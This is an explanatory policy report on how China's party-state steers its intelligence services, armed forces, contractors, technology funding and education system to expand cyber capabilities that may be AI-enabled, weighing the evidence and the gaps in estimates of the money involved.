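# How China uses state control of its technology sector and talent to expand AI-enabled cyber capabilities

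## Who runs Chinese cyber operations and what the state controls

China's intelligence services, police and armed forces break into foreign computer networks to steal information and, increasingly, to prepare for sabotage. Private Chinese companies do much of this work for them. The Chinese Communist Party has authority over all of these groups. The Party and the government bodies under it, which scholars together call the party-state, can fund technology companies, license them, buy from them and demand their help. Many Western officials believe that this control makes Chinese hacking stronger and will do the same for hacking with artificial intelligence (AI). They may well be right, but the size of the Chinese effort does not settle whether state control makes it stronger.

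The effort is large. In January 2024 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a congressional committee that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least fifty to one, even if all of those staff worked only on China. Lin (2026) repeats the figure in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a US government commission. The figure is an official's estimate, and the comparison is lopsided because it sets China's entire hacking workforce against a single American agency.

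The purpose of Chinese cyber operations has widened too. In May 2023 the US government warned publicly of Volt Typhoon, a set of Chinese intrusions into utilities and transport systems in the United States and Guam (Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon, *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace*, Statecraft & Strategy, 2026). American defence officials judge that the hackers probably want to be able to hinder American support for Taiwan in a conflict (Department of War, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, 2025). Salt Typhoon, which the US government disclosed in October 2024, was closer to ordinary spying and reached the networks of major American telephone companies.

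Beijing denies sponsoring any hacking. After American authorities seized web domains from one alleged Chinese group in August 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the accusation lacked evidence and that China combats hacking (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*, in the state-run Global Times). Much of what outsiders know about who does what in Chinese cyber operations therefore comes from targeted governments and security companies. Their attributions, or judgements of who is responsible, vary widely in confidence.

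### The spies, the police, the army and the contractors

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, oversees the secret police at home and spying abroad, and reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). After a 2022 hearing, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, judged in *China's Cyber Capabilities* that the MSS conducts most of China's cyberespionage worldwide. Lin, who runs the American company Twenty Technologies, says the MSS usually seeks long-term, covert access to foreign networks. In the best-known case, which hardly fits that description, hackers whom the United States and its allies tied to the MSS broke into Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, and unrelated hackers followed through the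 same openings. Within days the intruders had compromised an estimated 30,000 victims in the United States and up to 250,000 worldwide.

According to Lin, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police, hacks mostly to maintain control at home and pursue critics abroad, and it often hires outsiders to do it. The Department of War also links the ministry to Spamouflage, a campaign of fake social media accounts that has posted AI-generated content.

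The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the Party, gathers intelligence on foreign weapons and logistics and prepares to attack networks in wartime. The Department of War thinks China could, at a minimum, cause local disruptions in the United States lasting days to weeks, such as to a natural gas pipeline.

Contractors are private companies that carry out or support intrusions for state customers. Some hack first and look for a buyer afterwards. Lin cites American criminal cases from 2025 in which hackers worked partly to order and partly on their own initiative, then sold the results to several Chinese agencies. QTFY, the group whose domains the United States seized in August 2026, offers its services to the Chinese government and others, according to *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026). The US Department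 of War attributes Salt Typhoon to a Chinese cybersecurity firm.

Herpig (2026) argues in *Not Out of Control* that Beijing controls the security bureaus but spreads the tasking across the provinces and contracts out part of the work. In his view, it accepts the resulting looseness in order to run many campaigns at once. A senior FBI official has said publicly that China's hacker-for-hire market has got out of control, but Herpig's account seems better, since the contractors' main customers are state bodies that could stop buying. Control often means setting limits and paying for work, so there is usually no order from Beijing behind an individual intrusion.

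### The army's cyber force since 2024

Accounts of the PLA's cyber forces from before April 2024 are out of date. From the end of 2015 the PLA kept its space, cyber and electronic warfare units in one organisation, the Strategic Support Force, which the commission's study still places at the front of Chinese cyberwarfare. China dissolved it on 19 April 2024. Three new forces now answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. One, the Aerospace Force, took the space units, and another, the Information Support Force, runs the PLA's own networks.

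China's military reorganization made the Cyberspace Force responsible for hacking. The US Department of War lists the force's duties as cyberspace warfare, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, and psychological and influence operations. China's defence spokesperson mentioned only a defensive role, "promptly detecting and countering" intrusions, according to OODA Loop's *China's Military Reorganization Keeps Pace with the Times*. The reorganization also raised the cyber headquarters a grade, to the level of the regional theatre commands, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025).

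Analysts disagree about why China did this. The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) argues that the PLA probably always intended the Strategic Support Force to be temporary, a place for scattered units to develop until they could stand alone. Part of the evidence is that the force's staff department ranked no higher than the space and cyber headquarters it was supposed to direct, and the PLA did not fix this during a round of reforms in 2017.

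The same evidence would also fit a botched design. OODA Loop relays less flattering explanations, including that the force's components competed for money. Jamestown also acknowledges that scandal may have sped up the change. In 2023 investigators were reportedly looking into the force's commander and its former chief of staff, who was by then defence minister.

There is little sign yet that the reorganisation has made the PLA better at hacking. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) gives much of the credit for ten years of growing skill and discipline to the Cyberspace Operations Base, the part of the force that oversees offensive units, but nine of those years came before the reorganisation. The Department of War thinks the cyber units are probably still dealing with the disruption. During a large exercise around Taiwan in October 2024, China reportedly used cyber operations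 but failed to penetrate the Taiwanese military's internet systems.

### How the party-state steers companies

Like many countries, China has a military cyber command and a spy agency that hacks, but few governments have as much power over private companies.

The Party cell is the oldest instrument of control. The Party's constitution requires any workplace with three or more full Party members to form a Party organisation, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. The Party committee in a state-owned company considers major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee has no such formal power, but it gives officials a channel to management.

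The state also holds shares in technology companies. It owns some outright, and in others a stake of one percent can give it influence if a board seat comes with it. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a stake of that kind in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The state usually takes these small stakes to influence online content, and they are not evidence that a company helps hackers.

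State plans show companies where money and favour will go. Five-year plans name the priority industries, and narrower orders set deadlines. *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, cites Document 79, a 2022 order with a 2027 deadline for ending China's dependence on Western information technology. Such an order works largely through procurement. State-owned companies have to buy Chinese software, which gives Chinese vendors guaranteed customers. The security ministries and the PLA are also buyers and can ask for the tools they want.

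Licensing gives the state control by letting it withhold permission. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of swaying opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register the algorithm with the internet regulator. Other rules have narrower purposes but impose stronger controls. For example, companies must report newly found software flaws to the government, and officials can stop AI specialists from leaving the country.

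State control is messier in practice than on paper, and the government can have a great deal of power over a company without getting what it wants from it. According to ITIF, the central government issues vague directives, which local governments interpret creatively and sometimes use to benefit their friends. ITIF also cites a 2022 analysis of Chinese manufacturers that found little evidence that productivity rose as state subsidies increased.

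### What the security laws compel

Foreign officials often cite three Chinese laws as proof that no Chinese company can refuse to help the intelligence services. The most famous passage is Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), under which all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work, as the law provides. The duty is broad, partly because the law does not define intelligence work. Article 28 provides for up to fifteen days' detention for people who obstruct the intelligence services.

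It is less clear how much the 2017 National Intelligence Law changed. WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* contrasts it with the earlier Counterespionage Law, which obliged organisations to prevent and stop espionage against China. Helping the state's own intelligence work is a different and more offensive duty. However, *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian intelligence service, describes the law as largely codifying existing practice, with some significant new principles. If that is right, Chinese companies were already helping before 2017, and repealing the law would change less than its critics suppose.

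Article 7 does not order anyone to hack a foreign network, hand over an AI model or build a back door into a product. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, has long argued that Chinese law gives the state no power to demand back doors. That is a defensible reading of the text, but it offers little reassurance, because Chinese courts answer to the Party and a company that refused would have no independent body to appeal to.

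Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law requires citizens and organisations to give the police, the state security organs and the military "necessary support and assistance", without defining what is necessary. According to Lin, the 2021 Data Security Law sets grades of data protection, including a category of "core national data", and instructs the state to develop a market in data. Article 35 of that law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security organs need data for national security or a criminal investigation, once the agency has gone through a strict approval procedure. This lets the state obtain data that a company already holds, but does not oblige the company to steal more. Other governments can also compel companies to hand over data, though in democracies a court usually oversees this.

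The Chinese services do not publish how often they invoke these duties. The laws allow the state to ask for help and make refusal risky, but they do not show how much useful help the state gets.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of putting civilian technology, people and resources to military use and directing civilian research towards military needs. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and two years later became head of the body in charge of it. The Department of War describes it as working in practice, with companies, universities and laboratories supporting the PLA's modernisation and the state steering large investments into technologies with military uses. According to the commission's study, the policy lets the military call on civilian data centres for cyber operations, as well as militias of technically skilled civilians from telecoms companies,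 cybersecurity firms and universities.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai were more sceptical in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. They argued that fusion was largely an aspiration, that bureaucratic obstacles kept it from working as its planners hoped, and that American officials were mistaking China's plans for what it had achieved.

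The Department of War's own report partly supports the sceptics. It notes that state-owned enterprises still dominate China's defence sector and have little incentive to become more efficient. In July 2024, nine years after fusion became a national strategy, the Party leadership was still promising reforms to advance it. But Lin cites 2025 research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found firms from outside the traditional defence industry increasingly take part in the PLA's AI work.

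Fusion may also be easier for hacking than for most other technologies, because a small firm with a few talented people can sell an intrusion to a ministry without a factory or years of weapons trials. This is a reason to expect the pipeline to work better for cyber operations than for aircraft engines, but it doesn't prove that the pipeline does.

### What AI could add, and what would count as evidence

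The PLA calls the use of AI in war "intelligentization", and Xi told the Party congress in 2017 to speed it up. The term covers uses from drones to command systems. For cyber operations, it is more useful to define AI-enabled capability as the use of AI to find flaws, run intrusions, process stolen data, and defend networks.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an intruder can use. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, warns that AI tools can now find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. An intrusion also takes a good deal of other work, such as studying the target and deceiving its staff. The Department of War found that Chinese state-affiliated hackers were already using AI to help with this work in 2024, when the models were far weaker than today's.

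There is too much stolen data for people to read. Lin describes how intelligence services could combine location records, contacts, travel patterns and signs of financial stress into profiles of people worth recruiting or coercing. With AI, this sorting takes much less work.

The definition should include defence because the same tools that find flaws can help repair them. Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, seems to have this in mind. In the article Martin reported, Chen named two American AI models as a danger to China's infrastructure and wrote of "fully automated attack and defense". Ferren and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only months.

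The claim that state control expands China's AI-enabled cyber capabilities depends on three conditions, and each needs its own evidence. A state measure, such as a subsidy or a reporting requirement, has to give China more money, skilled people, known software flaws or AI models than it would have had anyway. Those resources have to reach the people who carry out operations. The operations have to become more numerous or better as a result.

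Evidence for one link between state control and AI-enabled cyber operations does not establish the others. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a talent pipeline of hundreds of thousands of people into the MSS and the PLA. It does not show how many of them ever work on an intrusion, let alone with AI. The security company CrowdStrike counted 150 percent more China-linked intrusions in 2024 than in 2023, a figure that the Department of War repeats. That count includes only intrusions CrowdStrike detected, so some of the rise may come from better detection, and it does not link the rise to a government policy or to AI.

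It is hard to establish how China's cyber capabilities would have developed without state control. Herpig notes that the Chinese market in access, infrastructure and hacking tools grew largely on its own before the state drew on it. If so, some of China's strength in this field came from having many capable programmers and a government willing to buy from them, and would probably have developed with far less state control.

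## State money for AI, chips and cybersecurity

The Chinese government announces very large sums for technology, and foreign accounts of its cyber power often repeat them. These sums are easy to misread because much of the money is not for AI, and almost none is openly for hacking. Some of it is also counted twice, and a good part is money the government only hopes other investors will contribute.

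### From the five-year plan to the company

A five-year plan commits little money by itself. China's legislature approved the current plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, in March 2026, according to a 2026 bulletin from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The plan aims for research spending to grow by at least 7 percent a year, as Times Higher Education's *China hikes research spending as self-reliance remains priority* (2026) reports. That target covers both company and state spending. The plan is more restrained on AI than its reputation suggests, and the Caixin Global commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone "remarkably subdued".

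Ministries then write programmes with specific figures. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published its own plan for information and communications. It projects 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure by 2030, according to *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026). AI computing power is supposed to grow more than fourfold, from 2,185 to 9,800 EFLOPS, a unit of one quintillion calculations per second. The plan also covers mobile base stations and household broadband, so the 3.8 trillion yuan is not an AI budget, although it is sometimes taken for one. Telecoms operators will presumably pay for much of that infrastructure out of their revenue.

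The central budget is firmer because it covers a single year and the finance ministry has to provide the money. It allots 426.42 billion yuan ($62 billion) to science and technology for 2026, 10 percent more than the year before, according to Wang (2026), in *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*. Central spending as a whole is due to rise by 5.5 percent. Here too, AI gets only part of the science and technology money. About 85 billion yuan is for basic research, according to Yicai Global's *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*, and nearly half of that goes to the Natural Science Foundation, which supports scientists in every field.

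Local governments also pay for much of Chinese science. MERICS (2026), a German think tank that studies China, combined central and local budgets and found that science spending rose by a modest 27 percent between 2019 and 2025. Defence spending rose by almost half over the same period.

State banks supply more money than the science budget does, on looser terms. China has three policy banks, which lend for purposes the government chooses. *China's Policy Banks Complete 800 Billion Yuan Financing Push* (Fan, 2026) reports that they put 800 billion yuan ($120 billion) into projects in 2026 through "new policy-financing instruments". The 2025 quota was 500 billion yuan. Emerging industries received a substantial share, but the government was also trying to prop up falling infrastructure investment.

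Some of this money goes to data centres. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of them. Government bonds and state investment funds would cover most of the cost, and bank loans and private capital would cover the rest. The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and buy at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. A buy-Chinese policy already covers state-owned companies' software, and this requirement would extend it to AI chips.

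Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already mentioned 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure. The figure was then a projection of all the investment the network would prompt, from any source. As people repeat such a forecast, they can easily start calling it a "state plan".

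Local governments also help companies with running costs. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power.

State support may reach a company as a cheap data centre, a government order or a state shareholder. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, used money from its founder's hedge fund to build the models that made its name, and state investors arrived afterwards. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) examined company records for DeepSeek's second funding round, which list China Mobile and China Telecom. Earlier press reports put the round at about 105.5 billion yuan. If that is right, China Mobile's share of roughly 7.7 percent came to about 8 billion yuan. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL each put in more. The Information's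 *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes the state-backed institutions in the round as among the country's most powerful, and their investment may give them influence over DeepSeek.

### The national funds

A guidance fund is a government-backed investment fund meant to draw private money into industries the state favours. The government puts in the first part of the capital, a management company raises the rest, and the fund buys shares in companies, either directly or through smaller sub-funds. In January 2026 Shanghai picked 17 such sub-funds, six of them for AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) gives the city's planned contribution as 4.71 billion yuan and the sub-funds' combined size, which includes money from other investors, as 22.89 billion.

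Beijing launched its newest national fund, a venture capital guidance fund, on 26 December 2025. The central government put in 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) and hopes to mobilise 1 trillion, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The fund's targets include chips and biotechnology. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) says the fund is meant to attract local governments, central state-owned enterprises, financial institutions and private investors, though only the private investors would clearly bring new money from outside the state.

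In February 2026 the fund for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei province, one of the three regional funds, raised its registered capital from 29.6 billion to 50 billion yuan, and three insurance companies joined. All three insurers are affiliated with China's sovereign wealth fund (Huanqiu, 2026), as is the firm that manages the regional fund. The capital is useful to start-ups, but it would be odd to describe these early contributions as private money attracted by the state.

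China set up its national AI industry fund in early 2025. The fund has 60.06 billion yuan to invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications over 13 years, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. That averages about 4.6 billion yuan a year, or roughly $700 million. The third national chip fund, its sole limited partner, put up 60 billion yuan of the total, so adding the two funds together counts that money twice. The Star (2025), citing an official, also reports the link between the two funds.

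That chip fund is the third round of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. China set it up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), nearly as much as the first two rounds combined. The finance ministry holds the largest stake, according to Fortune (2024), alongside state banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The fund has the clearest purpose of all these vehicles, because private investors have good reason to avoid chip factories, which cost billions and may lose money for a decade, and American export controls have made China's need for its own chips more pressing.

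The announced sums cover different periods and partly overlap, so they cannot sensibly be added up.

| Money | Announced sum | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT infrastructure plan | 3.8 trillion yuan | 2026–2030 | Telecoms, broadband and computing | Ma |
| Draft data-centre plan | 2 trillion yuan | Five years | Data centres, mostly with state money | Bloomberg |
| Venture capital guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan hoped for, 100 billion from the centre | From December 2025 | Several industries, including chips | Caixin Global |
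| Policy-bank instruments | 800 billion yuan | 2026 | Infrastructure and emerging industries | Fan |
| Central science budget | 426 billion yuan | 2026 | All sciences | Wang |
| Third chip fund | 344 billion yuan | From May 2024 | Chips, plus the AI fund's capital | Fortune |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | 13 years | AI | zhangxinyue |

### What a trillion yuan comes to in a year

The venture capital guidance fund has an announced total of 1 trillion yuan, but only 100 billion of that is central government money. The rest depends on who else contributes.

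Both sums are multi-year totals. If the fund invests evenly over ten years, which would be normal for a fund of this kind, the 1 trillion yuan comes to 100 billion a year, and the central government's part to 10 billion.

Most of that money will not go to AI. The fund has not published the share intended for AI, but AI accounted for six of the 17 sub-funds in the Shanghai batch, or about 35 percent. At that proportion, AI companies would receive 35 billion yuan a year if the fund attracted every investor it hopes for. They would receive 3.5 billion yuan a year, about $500 million, from the central government's contribution alone. Tencent's capital spending came to that much every four days in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in *Tencent says capital spending will stay at its peak in 2027* (Zheng, 2026).

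The money that has reached companies is smaller still. The Beijing regional fund's 50 billion yuan is registered capital, which is largely a promise to pay when asked. By mid-March 2026, the fund had signed up to four sub-funds and one direct investment and had made its first payments, according to GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch* (2026).

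The 35 percent and the ten years are assumptions, and different ones could double or halve the result, but they could not bring it near a trillion. Past fundraising also gives reason to doubt the larger number. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* found that by early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. Those funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of the target, from public and private sources together.

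### State and private spending compared

Bank of America expected China to spend $84 billion to $98 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, with $56 billion coming from the government and $24 billion from internet companies, as reported by Tech Wire Asia (2025). By this estimate, the government would fund more than half of this spending.

Other estimates give private companies a larger role. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) reports that the bank UBS put the 2025 capital spending of China's leading internet companies at about 400 billion yuan ($56.6 billion). The two banks may disagree less than they seem to, since UBS counted all capital spending and Bank of America counted only the part for AI. Still, the state's estimated share of Chinese AI spending changes a great deal depending on which bank's figure is used.

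Private spending has since jumped. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, spent 50.5 billion, up 60 percent, as Rao (2026) reports in *Cloud profits double, Alibaba's Q3 capital spending reaches 50.477 billion yuan*. The two companies spent about 253 billion yuan over the second and third quarters, based on the second-quarter figure for Tencent in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). At that pace, their annual spending would exceed the 400 billion yuan a year in the draft national data-centre plan.

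Not all of this spending bought extra computing power. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to higher prices for chip components, and Tencent actually paid out only 65.1 billion yuan in the quarter. The pace also cannot continue forever. Alibaba's operations and investments together used 34.5 billion yuan of cash in the third quarter, and its chief executive said it might lower its long-term computing targets because rules on computing power were changing around the world. Still, Alibaba does not need a guidance fund, because it was able to raise 80 billion Hong Kong dollars in August by selling new shares. It said it would spend all of that money on AI.

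American companies spent about ten times as much on data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, cited by BOFIT. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that AI investment inside the United States will be $581 billion in 2026. That is lower than the $794 billion usually given for the largest American technology companies because the bank subtracted what those companies were already spending in 2022 and what they spend abroad, then added spending by smaller and private firms.

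At their recent pace, Alibaba and Tencent would spend about $75 billion in a year, so Goldman Sachs's forecast of just over $70 billion for all the top Chinese internet firms in 2026 now looks too low. The draft state plan would add roughly $60 billion, bringing the total to less than a quarter of the American figure. The true gap is narrower, because the total excludes ByteDance and every other Chinese company, and data centres are cheaper to build in China. Even with generous allowances for these factors, state money does not bring China close to American spending.

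The gap in venture funding is similarly large. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion, while all Chinese AI start-ups raised less than a tenth of that over the same period, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. DeepSeek's latest round alone would have roughly doubled the Chinese total. American technology companies also have very profitable businesses outside cloud computing that can absorb the cost of AI, as the rating agency Moody's notes in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

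### Whether state money works

It is hard to tell whether state support makes companies better, because officials may pick companies that would have done well anyway. Economists have found ways to address this problem for part of the Chinese AI industry.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied companies that make facial recognition software. They collected the contracts these companies won from Chinese police departments, and records of the new software each company registered before and after winning them. They sorted the contracts by how much surveillance video the police department could collect. All the contracts bring money and an official customer, but those with well-equipped departments also give the company much more footage to train its software on.

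The companies with data-rich contracts developed substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor contracts. Both groups had won police work, which suggests that the difference came from the data rather than the money or connections. The economists suggest that a company can train an algorithm on police video and then use what it has learned in a product for shops or offices. The companies could hardly have bought the data that the state gave them.

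A related study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the suppliers then developed more products for both the state and private customers. Repression therefore helped the industry grow by increasing demand for its products.

Facial recognition is an especially favourable case because police cameras produce the data the product needs. Street video is of little use to a program that looks for software flaws. Police or intelligence agencies might have other data that would help with hacking, but neither study examined that, so neither provides evidence about cyber operations.

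*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, compares the AI companies that Chinese government funds invested in with those that private funds chose. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country. They also invested in companies that looked weaker at the time but later grew faster than the ones private funds had picked. Private investors tended to follow the government into a company, especially when the government fund belonged to the company's home region and the company had looked weak.

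This is the best evidence that guidance funds do more than waste money. Local officials may know things about a local firm that an investor in Beijing does not, and they pass that information on by investing. However, small companies often grow quickly in percentage terms. A state shareholder may also help a firm win state contracts, in which case its growth would come from favour and be weak evidence of how good its technology is.

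In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran an experiment in which Chinese fund managers rated made-up investor profiles, knowing that the researchers would use their answers to match them with real investors. On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. If the strongest private funds avoid government money, it will tend to flow through weaker ones, even if officials don't intend this.

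These results are compatible with the 2022 analysis of Chinese manufacturers that found little evidence that productivity rose with subsidies. State support appears to help most when it supplies something scarce, such as data or a first investor in a neglected city, while cash for an established company probably achieves less. By this standard, the case for state money is stronger in chips than in AI models, because Chinese AI companies can now raise tens of billions of yuan from private investors.

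### Waste, duplication and debt

China's earlier attempts to build a chip industry produced some successes, but also what Fortune calls "notable failures and corruption scandals." In the best-known failure, a Wuhan company promised a chip plant worth about 128 billion yuan but ran out of money. The local government took the company over in 2020, and it never produced chips commercially.

Government funds duplicate one another because each province and city wants its own AI and chip companies and sets up funds for the same industries. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments not to create investment funds to lure businesses to their area. A year later Beijing issued trial rules on where government funds should invest and how to assess their choices, which Cui and Zuo (2026) describe in *AI plus manufacturing policy and government investment funds*, a paper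 for the Chinese rating agency Dagong. The instruction has reached at least some lower levels of government. Shanghai's Huangpu district revised its rules in July 2026, and its *Measures for the Management of Government Investment Funds* (2026) forbid a second guidance fund for the same field and the same stage of investment. The need for such a rule in a single city district suggests that there are many funds.

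Data centres have had the same trouble. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that many of the AI data centres China had rushed to build were unused, and cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of new computing capacity was idle. China could have idle machines and a shortage of computing power at the same time because local governments had built centres where land and electricity were cheap, often with equipment that did not suit AI developers' needs. Demand has grown enormously since then, so the 80 percent figure is surely out of date.

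The government is also running short of money. The official deficit for 2026 is a record 5.89 trillion yuan, according to MERICS, excluding 4.4 trillion in special-purpose bonds and 1.3 trillion in ultra-long treasury bonds. Interest already takes almost a fifth of central government spending. Local governments are worse off. China's finance minister said in November 2024 that they had 14.3 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2023, mostly owed through companies they control. MERICS doubts that further large increases in technology spending are sustainable. Beijing could protect its favourite industries by cutting elsewhere, as the 2026 budget suggests it is doing, but the local governments that pay for much of the technology spending have less room to do this.

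### The cybersecurity industry

China's cybersecurity companies are small compared with its internet companies, though estimates of their size vary widely. MIIT put revenue from information security products and services at about 223 billion yuan in 2023. The China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a trade body, put the market that year at about 64 billion, only 1 percent more than in 2022. The ministry evidently uses a much wider definition. The alliance's figure for all of 2023 is less than Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

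In 2021 MIIT published a draft plan for the cybersecurity industry to grow by more than 15 percent a year and exceed 250 billion yuan by 2023. The draft also called for telecoms and other important industries to spend 10 percent of their information technology budgets on security. The cybersecurity industry did not reach 250 billion yuan on either measure, and its growth on the ministry's measure slowed to about 5 percent in 2024.

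Some leading companies did much worse than the average. Qi An Xin, one of the largest, lost about 1.4 billion yuan in 2024 as its revenue fell by a third, to about 4.3 billion. Venustech's revenue fell by about a quarter. Both sell heavily to government bodies and state-owned enterprises, and Qi An Xin blamed customers who had cut or postponed their spending. The party-state's debts have thus directly hurt an industry it says it wants to build up.

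Outsiders can trace little of the state's spending on cybersecurity, and what they can trace is mostly shareholdings. China Electronics, a state-owned group, paid about 3.7 billion yuan for a stake in Qi An Xin in 2019. China Mobile took control of Venustech in January 2024 after buying roughly 4 billion yuan of new shares. These deals gave the companies capital and brought them closer to the state, but did not protect either from the fall in orders.

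Most of the industry sells defensive products, such as firewalls and monitoring services. The same companies employ people who know how to break into networks, and some of the companies have worked for the security services. A slump might push more companies towards that work, or lead them to train and keep fewer skilled people, but revenue figures cannot show which.

### No public budget for offensive operations

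China publishes no budget for offensive cyber operations. Its defence budget gives no separate figure for the Cyberspace Force, and the Ministry of State Security publishes no accounts. Leaks and court cases are the main evidence of what provincial police and security bureaus pay contractors. Any total for Chinese spending on hacking is therefore a guess, even when it comes from a Western official with access to intelligence that the public cannot check.

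AI spending is not a substitute for the missing number. Alibaba and Tencent spend most of their AI money on computing for cloud customers, chatbots, office software and assistants inside messaging apps. The public chip and AI funds have industrial aims, and none of them reports how much of its money ends up with the security services.

The cost of hacking with AI is largely separate from the cost of developing it. Training a leading model is expensive, but many Chinese developers publish theirs as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A contractor with a few rented machines or a criminal gang in another country can use such a model without paying for the research behind it.

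## Training the cyber workforce

Even when AI carries out much of an intrusion, people still have to choose the targets, judge the results and handle problems. China's government has spent more than ten years building a system to train such people. It starts with standard university degrees, continues with hacking contests and practice networks, and leads to jobs in the ministries, the PLA and their contractors.

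In the 2000s, Chinese universities had few dedicated cyber programmes, according to the British think tank RUSI, and hackers mostly taught themselves. In CyberScoop's *How Xi Jinping leveled-up China's hacking teams*, the American analyst Dakota Cary describes how one of them, Tan Dailin, started in his dormitory room in Sichuan and ended up hacking for the government full time. A Chinese policymaker of the time compared the search for such people to looking for flowers in a wheat field. Cary also wrote or co-wrote the main studies of China's AI teaching, hacking contests and practice networks, so much of what outsiders know depends on what he chose to count.

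### Degrees and designated schools

In 2014 Xi Jinping set up a Party group on cybersecurity, which soon told the Ministry of Education to standardise cybersecurity degrees. A board of academics borrowed from an American government programme to list what graduates should be able to do, and the ministry applied the list nationwide in 2015. The degree has an official number, 0839. A bank or an intelligence service can now expect graduates of different universities to have roughly the same basic training.

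Two years later the ministry and the internet regulator began designating "World-Class Cybersecurity Schools". This program too had an American model, in which the National Security Agency and other agencies certify university courses. China named seven schools in 2017 and four more in 2019. The title apparently brings prestige but no money. One of the eleven is the PLA's Information Engineering University, and two of the civilian schools signed an agreement in 2017 to help supply the PLA's cyber force with talent.

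Cary (2021), in *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used course lists and professors' web pages to check whether these schools taught AI alongside cybersecurity. He found at least one class on AI or machine learning in the cybersecurity programmes of eight of the eleven. Of 20 American programmes certified in cyber operations, only one had such a class, and it was optional.

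The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a school counted even if it offered only one optional class. At Beihang University in Beijing, only doctoral students could take the class. Cary could not see the course lists of two of the Chinese schools, and his study is inconsistent about Shandong University, which has no AI class in the main table but one in the appendix. He also acknowledges that teaching quality is hard to judge. The study predates the chatbots that made AI an everyday tool for programmers, so it is a poor guide to what students learn now. Official expectations have also kept changing, and in June 2026 MIIT's talent exchange centre circulated a draft revision of its 2023 skill requirements for cybersecurity jobs.

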